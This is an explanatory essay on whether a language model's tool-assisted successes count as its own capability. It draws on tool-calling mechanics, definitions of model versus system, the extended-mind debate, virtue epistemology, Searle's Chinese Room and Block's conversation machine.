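# Whether Tool-Assisted Success Should Count as an AI System's Capability

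## How a language model uses tools, and what "capability" can mean

A large language model is a neural network, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes in text and produces text one fragment at a time. Few people now use one by itself. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude connect the model to calculators, code interpreters, search engines and other programs, which developers call tools, and feed the results back to it. When such a product uses a tool to reach a correct answer, some observers credit the model with the ability, others credit only the product as a whole, and others say the tool produced the answer.

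Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and gathered definitions from regulators, standards bodies and other institutions. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that uses them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and anything else the builder has connected, such as a database for lookups, a store of memories or a mechanism for calling tools. The software that connects these parts is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It passes the model's requests to the tools, manages what the model reads and sets what it may do.

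A Chinese court has already had to draw this line, in a case Sun and colleagues discuss about a chatbot application named AlienChat. The court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had elicited the behaviour.

### One multiplication, step by step

Suppose a user asks for 48,271,936 times 73,905,284, and the product has a calculator attached. The right answer is 3,567,551,139,309,824.

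Before the model produces a word, the harness assembles its input, which includes the question and a list of the available tools. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as four things: a name *n*, a description *d*, the parameters *p* that it accepts, and the executable program *e*. The model receives only the first three, not the program, which contains all the arithmetic. Given a question *q* and a single tool, the model draws its output *s* from the probability distribution *P*(*s* | *q*, *n*, *d*, *p*).

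The model next produces a request. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published a trace of this step in which the user typed "1,984,135 * 9,343,116". The model wrote that the calculator was the relevant tool and that the user had supplied the whole expression. It then produced a call to the calculator with the input 1984135 * 9343116, without the commas, which converted the user's notation into the program's. In the eight-digit case, the input would be 48271936 * 73905284. The request also includes the tool's name and an identifying code. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the code lets the harness match the result to the call later.

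Here the model stops. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the request, passes the expression to the calculator and gets sixteen digits back. It then sends the model a new input containing the original question, the model's request and the result. The model writes either another request, which the harness handles in the same way, or the reply that the user sees. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence, so this division of labour is not specific to one company.

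| Job | Part that does it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that a calculator would help | Model | It answers without making a call |
| Writing the expression | Model | A wrong digit or operation reaches the calculator |
| Computing the product | Calculator, started by the harness | The program has a fault or a size limit |
| Reading the result and replying | Model | It miscopies a digit or misreads an error message |

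Failures in the first two rows happen in practice. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave hard competition mathematics to Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It scored 66.0% with no tool. With a Python interpreter available, it scored 58.0% and averaged 0.00 calls per attempt. On one counting problem, the same model worked in text until it reached the impossible value of 75.625, then called Python once with its mistaken assumptions written into the code. Python ran the code correctly, but the code rounded down to a whole number, and the model answered 75. The correct answer was 88.

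### Calls by the model, and work the harness does unprompted

In the multiplication example, the model's own output triggered the calculator call. A developer could instead build a harness that detects arithmetic in the user's message, runs the calculator and places the product in the input before the model starts. The user would see the same reply, but the model would do only the step in the last row of the table. Retrieval often works this way, with the harness fetching passages from a database and adding them to the model's input without the model requesting them. Who runs the tool is a separate question from what triggers it. Anthropic, for instance, runs web searches on its own servers, and one request can trigger several searches before a reply comes back, but the model still writes each query.

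Memory is harder to classify as part of the model or as a tool. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, describes plain language models as "essentially stateless", meaning that they keep nothing from one run to the next. The harness compensates by resending the conversation at every round, which is why it has to send the calculator's result back together with the original question. When a conversation outgrows the space available, part of it has to be removed. Suppose the model does the multiplication by the school method, writing eight rows of partial products and then adding them. If the harness cut the first two rows to save space, the total would be wrong even though the model had made no arithmetic mistake. Memory can also be provided as a tool. Anthropic publishes a standard memory tool that lets the model request that notes be saved or read, and the application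 carries out the requests. So if a test report states only "no tools", readers can't tell how much help with memory the model had.

### Who can multiply?

In the plainest sense, the calculator can do the multiplication. Given the expression, it returns the right product every time, but it could not answer a question in words about the weight of 48,271,936 parcels.

The system as a whole can also have a capability, which fits what the user observes. Sun and colleagues choose not to define models by tasks such as prediction or recommendation, because these functions may come from the interaction between a model and the parts around it.

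The claim that the model can multiply needs further support. Either the model must get the sixteen digits right without the calculator, or there must be a reason why getting them right with the calculator is enough. Each model has to be tested to find out whether it can do this without the calculator. Hallinan and colleagues remark in passing that language models are often unreliable even at adding numbers, but they do not measure this, so their remark cannot show whether any particular current model can multiply unaided.

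Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist, thinks problems start when speakers don't specify which of these things they mean. If a model did impressive arithmetic with a calculator attached, the claim that "LLMs can do X" is "at best, under-specified". At worst it is misleading, because someone choosing a model for a mathematics tutor may expect the same accuracy from a model without a calculator. Trott would call the combination an "LLM-equipped software tool". He quotes a stricter view from the computational linguist Tal Linzen, who wrote in a post on X that science needs a clear definition of a language model, for example a network trained only by self-supervision (roughly, by predicting text), and that once somebody adds a Python interpreter "it's no longer an LLM".

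Their reason is partly theoretical. Psychologists disagree about whether exposure to language is enough to produce an understanding of other people's mental states. If a plain language model behaved as if it had that understanding, this would be evidence that exposure is enough. The evidence would be much weaker if the behaviour appeared only after engineers added a separate memory module.

Linzen's sample definition is hard to apply to commercial products because, as Trott notes, many of their models have had other kinds of further training before anyone attaches a tool. Sun and colleagues count such retrained parameters as part of the model, so they would disagree with Linzen there but agree with him about the interpreter. Trott's boundary is also unclear in places. He asks whether the whole web is part of a system that has a search engine, and leans towards counting the model, its calls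 and the pages it opened for the task. This view borrows from the philosophical debate over whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. Wherever the boundary falls, the core of the argument is that people should report what was attached. This applies to sceptics too, since "LLMs cannot multiply large numbers" is under-specified when the speaker tested a model with its calculator off and the listener's model has one on.

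### Capability as success when the system tries

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from philosophy, that a person is able to do something if they would do it when they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the settings for picking each word, and the software around the model. "Trying" here refers to a pattern in the outputs and does not imply that models have a will. On this account, a model may fail under a bad prompt despite having the capability, or succeed by luck without it.

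They offer a test for whether a model is trying. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but only by coincidence. If 23 is changed to 24, a model that was adding would change its output, while this one would not. Changes that do not affect the sum, such as writing "plus" for the sign, should leave the answer the same. The same test works for the eight-digit multiplication. If the second number is raised by one, the product must grow by exactly 48,271,936, to 3,567,551,187,581,760. If "times" is replaced with "multiplied by", the product must not change. A model that uses its calculator properly passes both checks.

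It is less clear which system has passed the test. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function and count everything around it, including plug-ins and programs that execute the model's code, as background conditions. They do not work through the case of a calculator. Read literally, their definition requires only that the model reliably succeed under *some* conditions, and having a calculator attached looks like one such condition. On this reading, a model that reliably multiplies with a calculator would be able to multiply, even if it had never produced a sixteen-digit product unaided.

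They do guard against a related problem, a prompt that already contains the answer. In that case the model is only repeating the answer, so its success does not count. We could check whether reading off a calculator is also repeating by rigging the calculator to return a wrong number. If the model passes that number on, the best explanation of its final output is that it repeats whatever the tool returns. But its earlier output, the request to the calculator, depended on the two numbers in the question, and nobody had supplied that request in advance. So the account clearly implies that the model can obtain the product, but awkwardly gives no single answer to whether it can multiply.

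Harding and Sharadin also consider a perfect filter that blocks every harmful reply a model would give. They argue that the system of model and filter lacks the harmful ability, but the model keeps it. By the same reasoning, adding a calculator would give the system an ability but leave the model unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws the same distinction, listing scaffolding among the techniques that improve a system "without changing the underlying model".

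But Harding and Sharadin also hold that a feature that stays fixed across every evaluation may reasonably count as part of the model, and that where to draw the model's boundary is largely a convention. If nobody ever tested or sold the model without its calculator, "the model can multiply" would become true by that convention.

### Ability or opportunity?

Philosophers distinguish having an ability from having the chance to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires a racquet, a ball and a place to stand. By analogy, switching off the calculator would be like taking away the player's racquet, and the model would lose an opportunity but keep the ability.

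Whether a calculator is like a racquet depends on how the ability is described. Serving requires a racquet by definition, but people can multiply without calculators, and a calculator gives the result to anyone who types in the expression. Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022) quotes a closer parallel. A husband tells a doctor that his wife, whose hands are almost useless, has written a note on a special computer with a wand and a very sensitive keyboard. "She's able to write?" the doctor asks, shocked. She is if writing means composing sentences, because the computer supplies only the keystrokes, but the note is no evidence that she can write by hand. Similarly, a calculator is an opportunity to exercise the ability to work out which calculation a problem needs and get it done, but it is a substitute for the ability to carry out the multiplication.

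The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin with a further distinction, between narrow and wide abilities. A thing's narrow abilities depend only on its internal make-up, so exact duplicates share them, while its wide abilities also depend on its surroundings. This distinction suits software unusually well because engineers can make exact duplicates of a model. If one copy has a calculator and the other doesn't, they differ only in their wide abilities.

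Skill with the calculator is itself a narrow capability, since it is stored in the trained parameters. Anthropic reports that Claude calls certain standard tools more reliably than custom equivalents because its training included thousands of successful runs with the standard ones. Training on tool use can also make a model worse at working without tools. When Cheng and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model only on examples of tool use, its accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. With no interpreter present, it still wrote programs and made up their output. Mixing in examples of plain reasoning brought its accuracy without tools back up to 49.0%.

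The ability worth measuring depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a product needs to know how reliably the whole system performs with the tools it will have in use. A scientist studying what training on text can produce needs the model's results without tools, and a separate account of what each added part contributes. Anyone comparing a machine with people has to state which aids each side had, since people also multiply eight-digit numbers better with a calculator than with a pencil. Safety testers want to know the most a model could do with whatever tools a determined user might attach. Because it is so hard to show that a model lacks a capability, they deliberately work to draw out its best performance, a process they call elicitation.

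## Otto's notebook and the chatbot that looks things up

Trott draws on a debate about notebooks and minds that began with Clark and Chalmers (1998). *The extended mind* argued that some thinking, and even some beliefs, can lie outside the body. According to a footnote, Clark believed this more strongly than Chalmers. If they are right about a man with a notebook, the same might hold for a language model with a search engine. We might then be tempted to credit the model with whatever the search engine contributes.

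### A man, a notebook and a museum

The argument starts with Tetris, a video game in which players judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. Rotating the shape mentally takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work and differs only in location, and an opponent can't appeal to location without assuming the point in dispute.

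Philosophers now call the general rule the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the thinking if it does a job that we would readily count as thinking had it happened inside the head.

The best-known application concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it too, before he opened the notebook. They consider it "one step too many" to explain his walk by his belief that the address is in the notebook and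 the address written there, just as it would be to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers add a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. Since only the notebooks differ, they conclude that the two men's beliefs differ because of something outside their heads.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

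- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically trusts what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the last feature, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. They also don't require constant access. Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps, and we still think she has her beliefs then.

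### Coupled to a mind, or part of one?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. The answer is "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of a thinker's mental equipment from the fact that it interacts closely with the thinker. A nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. Bourbaki's short introduction to the debate, *The Extended Mind*, gives another of their examples, in which the heart pumps blood to the kidneys but only the kidneys filter it.

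Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a mind depends on its own nature. They propose that mental processes must involve content that does not depend on social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do only because English speakers use them that way, whereas a thought can be about a tree without any such agreement. Adams and Aizawa also think that brains process information by principles that notebooks and DVD players don't share. They concede that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process mental, so their own criterion is also a proposal.

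Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* with a joke of his own, in which a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks there is a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey. This is absurd only because single neurons don't think, yet they are still parts of a system that does. Clark says that he and Chalmers were asking when a notebook belongs to a larger system that thinks, not whether the notebook itself thinks, and the four features were their answer. In response to the objection about convention, he imagines Martians whose brains store exact pictures of pages of text to read later. We would surely count the pictures as part of Martian memory, although the words in them get their meaning from convention.

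This answers the pencil example, but it relies entirely on the features. If they are too weak, Adams and Aizawa's complaint applies in a stronger form, because even close interaction of that particular kind would not make something part of a mind.

### The rival description, and the swelling mind

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert offers a more cautious account of the same facts, called embedded cognition. On this account, people rely on their surroundings heavily and in surprising ways, but their thinking stays inside them. For example, if a friend is the only other person in a room, you can find her by looking for anything that moves, without forming a detailed mental picture of the room. The room makes the task easier but doesn't become part of your mind. Similarly, a thing's surroundings can help explain it without being part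 of it. A historian must know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Both descriptions predict that Otto will arrive at 53rd Street, so watching him walk there can't show which is right. Rupert argues that where extended cognition explains nothing more, we should keep the description that requires less change to our existing beliefs. By that standard, Otto is skilled at using his notebook, which contains the address.

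Rupert also worries that the theory gives people too many beliefs. Otto can ring directory enquiries whenever he needs a telephone number. The operator is always available and easy to reach, and Otto trusts what he hears. By the first three features, he already believes the number of every listed person in the country, which is absurd. Requiring earlier endorsement avoids this result, since he has never considered most of those numbers. But ordinary beliefs don't need conscious endorsement, so it seems arbitrary to require it only of those stored outside the body. The requirement also gives a special role to what happens inside the person, when the point of the theory was that the boundary of the body has no special importance.

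Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their criteria, unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". That exception covered few people in 1998 but covers many now, and it describes a chatbot with built-in web search rather well. So the worry is harder to dismiss for chatbots than it was for Otto.

Another objection is that, even if role matters more than location, the notebook doesn't play the role of memory. *The Write Kind of Memory* (Popple, 2026) points out that human memory reconstructs what it recalls, while a notebook returns what somebody wrote. Similarly, a language model that answers from its trained parameters generates the words afresh, while a database supplies stored passages word for word.

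### Digital Andy

Clark later worked on a practical version of the question with Smart and Clowes. Their paper, *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025), describes a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They left the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo unchanged and gave the model access to 58 of his publications, including seven books. The collection contains about 980,000 words, far too many for the model to read with each question.

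The system therefore has to select which text to give the model. The developers cut the text into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. A second model turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for pieces with similar meanings. When a user types a question, an application converts it into a list in the same way and calculates its distance from each piece by adding up the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The application then sends the model the 20 nearest paragraphs or the five nearest sections, along with the question and instructions to use the retrieved information and answer as Andy Clark.

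Smart and colleagues asked the model 20 questions under four setups: with paragraphs, with sections, with no passages but an instruction to impersonate Clark, and with no passages and the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. They also asked other questions, including one about Clark's cat, Lolo. Three of the questions show the pattern.

| Question | With paragraphs | With sections | Impersonation only | Standard instruction |
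|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is wideware? (a term of Clark's) | Right | Right | Right | Did not know the word |
| Who is Otto? | Right | Right | Right | Explained the name's Germanic origins |
| Question about Lolo | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The third column surprised the researchers because merely telling the model to be Andy Clark brought out knowledge it must have acquired in training. The fourth column therefore understates the model's knowledge.

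Otto needs his notebook because he doesn't remember the address. If the model already knew much of Clark's philosophy, the database may have been largely redundant, which weakens the comparison with Otto. Smart and colleagues respond with a case in which Inga has a notebook too. If she looks up the museum and acts on what she reads, it should not matter that she could have remembered. Likewise, someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper is using the paper even if they could have done it in their head. It would matter if Inga read the page and then ignored it.

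The evidence that the model used the passages is suggestive but thin. The model sometimes mentioned "retrieved information" despite an instruction not to. With the passages, it also made a connection that Clark draws between a puzzle called the Dark Room Problem and his theory of the predictive brain, which it missed without them. But the researchers recorded only one answer per question in each set-up, and judged the quality informally themselves. The question about Lolo the cat provides better evidence, because the model got it right only when the application found a paragraph that mentioned Lolo. The longer sections failed because the search did not return one that mentioned him.

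A more direct test is to change a fact in the database and see whether the model's answer changes too, just as Otto's twin went to 51st Street because his notebook had the wrong address. If the model keeps giving the original fact, it is answering from its parameters.

**The agency problem.** Otto decides to open his notebook. In Digital Andy, the application receives the question, searches the database, writes the prompt and calls the model, which doesn't request the passages and can't reject them. Smart and colleagues consider a case in which Otto's friend George looks things up for him. If George responds to Otto's requests, or watches Otto and anticipates his needs, the notebook might still count as part of Otto's memory. Digital Andy's application does neither. Because the application controls the whole process, one could as easily call the model part of the application's extended processing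 as call the application part of the model's.

For this reason they conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. They add in a footnote that they do not all agree about how important the agency problem is or what follows from it, and that the views are those of the lead author, Paul Smart. They don't say who disagrees. The conclusion therefore does not mean that Clark has retracted his views about Otto.

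The verdict also depends on a change in what "Digital Andy" means. Early in the paper, the name refers to the model together with the retrieved information, but in the argument about agency it refers to the model alone. The system that includes the application does trigger its own lookups. The argument shows only that the model has not extended itself into the database, so it doesn't count against the capability of the whole system.

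### When the model decides to search

Smart and colleagues expect a different design, active retrieval, to avoid both problems. The model searches only when it is likely to answer badly from its own parameters. The method estimates this from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a first attempt, since low probabilities suggest that it is unsure. The lookup is then less likely to be redundant, because it happens when the model's own knowledge falls short. The model is also no longer a passive recipient, because its own state triggers the lookup. Smart and colleagues mention ChatGPT's ability to search the web without an explicit instruction as a step in the same direction.

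Some of the agency problem may remain. If a separate program reads the probabilities and starts the search, part of the decision still happens outside the model. A model that writes its own search query has a stronger claim to agency. The harness still has to run the query and return the results, and Smart objected to Digital Andy partly because the application stood between the model and the database in both directions. But Otto's hands and eyes also stand between his brain and his notebook. Clark and Chalmers did not think that reading with his eyes disqualified the notebook, so a harness that relays messages accurately should not disqualify a search engine.

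A language model may also have no mind to extend. Adams and Aizawa require content that does not depend on convention, which might exclude the model itself, even without its tools. Smart and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing to speak of extended *computation* instead of extended thought. That is enough to decide which parts perform a task, but it means giving up the claim that the parts form a mind.

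### Whose success is it?

Whether a tool is part of a mind is a separate question from whether a success is to someone's credit. Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* gives the example of a footballer who needs gravity to bend a free kick over a wall. Gravity is not part of the player's skill, but nobody gives the player less credit because of it. The paper connects the extended mind with virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain knowledge by the knower's abilities. Virtue epistemologists such as John Greco and Ernest Sosa hold that to say someone knows something is partly to credit them for getting it right. The person deserves that credit if they got it right by using their abilities properly.

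Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. One gust of wind may blow a skilful shot off course and another may blow it back onto the target. The shot is skilful and it hits, but it doesn't hit *because of* the skill, as it would have to for the hit to be fully the archer's success.

Sabinus was a rich Roman with a terrible memory who bought slaves, had them memorize epic and lyric poetry, and stationed them at the end of his couch at dinner. He would ask them for verses and try, often unsuccessfully, to repeat them. Wheeler is kinder to him than the philosopher Seneca, who told the story, but Sabinus's case shows that triggering the lookup is not enough for credit. He chose when to ask, the slaves were always at hand, and he presumably trusted them, but they supplied most of the skill in producing a line of Homer.

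Duncan Pritchard's account adds a condition that Sabinus seems not to meet. According to *Extended Epistemology*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pritchard thinks an outside device can support a person's knowledge if the person has integrated it into their cognitive character, roughly their settled abilities for finding things out. Otto's notebook plausibly meets this condition because he has long been in the habit of writing in it and consulting it, unlike a stranger's guidebook used once.

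Philosophers disagree about how much of the success must come from the person. On the more demanding form of virtue epistemology, knowledge requires a success due mainly to the knower's own ability. Pritchard (2010) argued that this form does not fit with extended cognition, since a good notebook may explain more of the success than its owner does. Kelp (2011) replied that such cases raise no new problem and that several virtue theories can deal with them in familiar ways. On the more flexible view in *Distributed cognitive agency in virtue epistemology* (2012), the agent who earns the credit may be an individual or a group of people and things, depending on the situation.

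The demand for credit is also in tension with automatic trust. Otto's notebook resembles memory partly because he never questions it, but a person who never questions a source seems to deserve less credit when it happens to be right. Clark addresses a similar tension in *What 'Extended Me' knows* (2015). He proposes that checking can happen unconsciously, for instance when the brain compares what it receives with what it predicted. Someone could then rely on a notebook without deliberation and still quickly notice when an entry looked wrong.

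The two questions do overlap when the information has not been looked up yet. Wheeler discusses an experiment in which people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would delete the statements later recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. According to Wheeler, between lookups, people in the second group know the saved facts if the computer is part of their memory, but know only how to find them if they merely depend on it. The same choice arises for a chatbot before it searches. After it has searched and answered, however, we can ask how much of its success is due to its abilities without first deciding where its mind ends.

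### The conditions applied to a code interpreter

If a user asks a model with a Python interpreter how many prime numbers there are below 100,000, the model can write a short program that strikes out the multiples of each prime and counts the numbers that remain. The harness runs the program, and the model reports the result, 9,592.

*Constant use* depends partly on habit, so having the interpreter switched on is not enough. The Qwen model that almost never called its interpreter in Cheng and colleagues' tests was unlike Otto, who consults his notebook regularly. A model that regularly uses code for long calculations is more like him. *Easy access* is usually satisfied, though a harness with a short time limit might stop a longer program before it finishes.

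*Automatic trust* holds if the model just passes on what Python returns. A model that reran the program after getting an impossible count would be less trusting, and would deserve more credit for that reason. *Earlier endorsement* hardly applies. Otto once accepted the address and wrote it down, but the model has never endorsed a count that the program has only just produced. The four features describe memory, while an interpreter mostly carries out a process. Adams and Aizawa notice a similar mismatch with a pencil, since a mathematician doesn't retrieve information from it.

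The parity principle is the better guide for a process. If the model had struck out the multiples in its own written reasoning, we would count that as the model's work, so by parity we should also count the interpreter's run. Adams and Aizawa could answer that Python works by different principles from the model and runs a program the same way whoever wrote it. On Rupert's view, the model's programming skill and an ordinary computer explain the result just as well.

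The redundancy problem is easy to overlook here. The figure 9,592 appears in mathematical reference works, so the model may have learned it in training. A tester could rig the interpreter to find out whether the answer came from training or from the program, or could ask for the primes between two arbitrary limits, where a memorised answer is unlikely. The agency problem is milder than for Digital Andy, because the model writes both the program and the request to run it.

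Credit depends on what the model supplied. If it wrote the program, the answer is right because the model interpreted the question correctly, chose a method that works and expressed it correctly. If it called a ready-made function for counting primes, it deserves credit for recognising the problem and finding the function. If the harness detected the question and inserted the count without the model requesting it, the model deserves credit only for reading the count. The model didn't strike out the multiples itself in any of these cases, so it deserves no credit for that step.

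To meet Pritchard's integration requirement, a model would need a stable disposition to write code when code helps and to notice when the output makes no sense, so one good program would not be enough. Anthropic's account of Claude's practice with standard tools suggests that training can provide some of this disposition. When Qwen wrote false assumptions into its code, the fault was the model's, and anyone who blames the model for that program has reason to give it some credit for a sound one.

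## Searle's Chinese Room and the sceptics of machine understanding

Someone can credit a model with writing a sound program and still deny that it understands the program or the question. The best-known argument for this denial comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), in which Searle imagined using a set of rules to answer questions perfectly in a language he did not know.

### The man and his rule book

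The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument was a response to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers can tell without being told that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could also answer questions like whether he ate the hamburger, because it stored the kind of information people have about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that the program literally understood the story.

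Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for choosing which characters to hand back based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well. The people outside cannot tell from his answers that he understands the English but none of the Chinese.

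A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks in the Chinese case, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He still accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, and he allows that an artificial device with the same causal powers might understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* applies his conclusion to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. If Searle is right, a machine could pass the test without understanding anything.

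The man in the room uses the rules as a tool, and without them he couldn't answer a single question in Chinese. Searle thinks people are speaking metaphorically when they say that a simpler tool, such as an adding machine, knows how to add, because tools are extensions of human purposes. Literally, an adding machine understands nothing and is "not in that line of business". On this view, connecting a calculator to a model can't add any understanding, since the calculator has none.

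### Does the room understand?

In the systems reply, Searle's critics argued that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man does not. The system includes the man, the ledger of rules, scratch paper, pencils and stores of Chinese symbols. People reason similarly when they credit an AI product with an ability that its model lacks.

Searle replies that the man could memorise the ledger and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system. For Searle, then, moving the rules from the book into the head makes no difference. Clark and Chalmers likewise thought it made no difference that Otto's information was in a notebook and not in his head, but they reached the opposite conclusion about what the mind includes.

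Some defenders then say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He also argues that the only reason to believe in the second subsystem is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. He adds that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, yet nobody wants to say that it understands.

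The memorisation answer infers that because the man does not understand, no part of him does. Inferences of this kind often fail. Few people know how to keep their blood sugar steady, yet their bodies do it. A later version of the systems reply, the virtual mind reply, builds on this objection by holding that running the program may produce a mind distinct from both the man and the room. But Searle is right that his critics need to say what makes something understand, beyond giving correct answers.

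Two recent papers offer criteria that credit different things. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) credits the rule book. A Chinese questioner could ask for the sum of any two numbers, so a finite book would need an algorithm that works for numbers its writers never considered. The paper expressly distinguishes this from the systems reply. By the same reasoning, a calculator would know how to multiply, but a model that merely called it would not. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), understanding requires an agent that can use a model of something to work out, at least approximately, some of that thing's properties. The paper notes that, for supporters of the systems reply, the agent is the person and the room together. A language model and its calculator could form an agent in the same way.

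Searle would reject both criteria because symbol manipulation could satisfy them. *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, posted online in 2025, defends him by arguing that if the part that manipulates the symbols has no understanding, there is even less reason to expect it in the whole. It argues that anyone who does expect it must provide positive evidence.

Searle also considered a version in which the computer controls a robot with a camera and limbs. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this, so he understands no more than before. To adapt this to tool use, suppose the rules tell him to copy certain characters onto a card and push it through a second slot, where a calculator returns another card. He would be using a calculator correctly without knowing that he was doing arithmetic. A model's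 position is similar in one respect, because the harness usually returns a tool's result as more text.

### A machine with every answer on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

A person could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine stores the list on tape. If the user types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject. Block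 thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark that it makes.

Nobody could build this machine. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation takes 100 of them. That gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers this objection by saying that a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. His reply works against the definition, but good conversation can still count as evidence. Since no real system could hold the full table, one that talks sensibly about everything must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

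Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He doesn't require machines to think as people do, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He objects only to particular kinds of process. For example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block says that a performance misleads us about the performer to the degree that it merely echoes another system's intelligence.

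A model that copies out a calculator's sixteen digits resembles Jones, at least in how it produces the digits. But Jones makes no chess decisions at all, whereas a model that reads a word problem and works out what to calculate has made decisions that the calculator could not make. Its performance is therefore more than copying.

### What a system knows and what it does

Psychologists have long dealt with behaviour that misrepresents ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer, as if surprised, at puppet shows in which an object floats without support. They know that things fall but can't control their hands well enough to hold on. In another case, changing the test confirmed a real difference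 in ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. A student can succeed without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because she panics. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that machines have knowledge in the human sense. They complain that researchers are quick to doubt that a model's successes show competence but rarely doubt that its failures show a lack of it. A student who fails to solve a problem in her head may solve it at once with pen and paper, so testing her only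 without paper would underestimate her.

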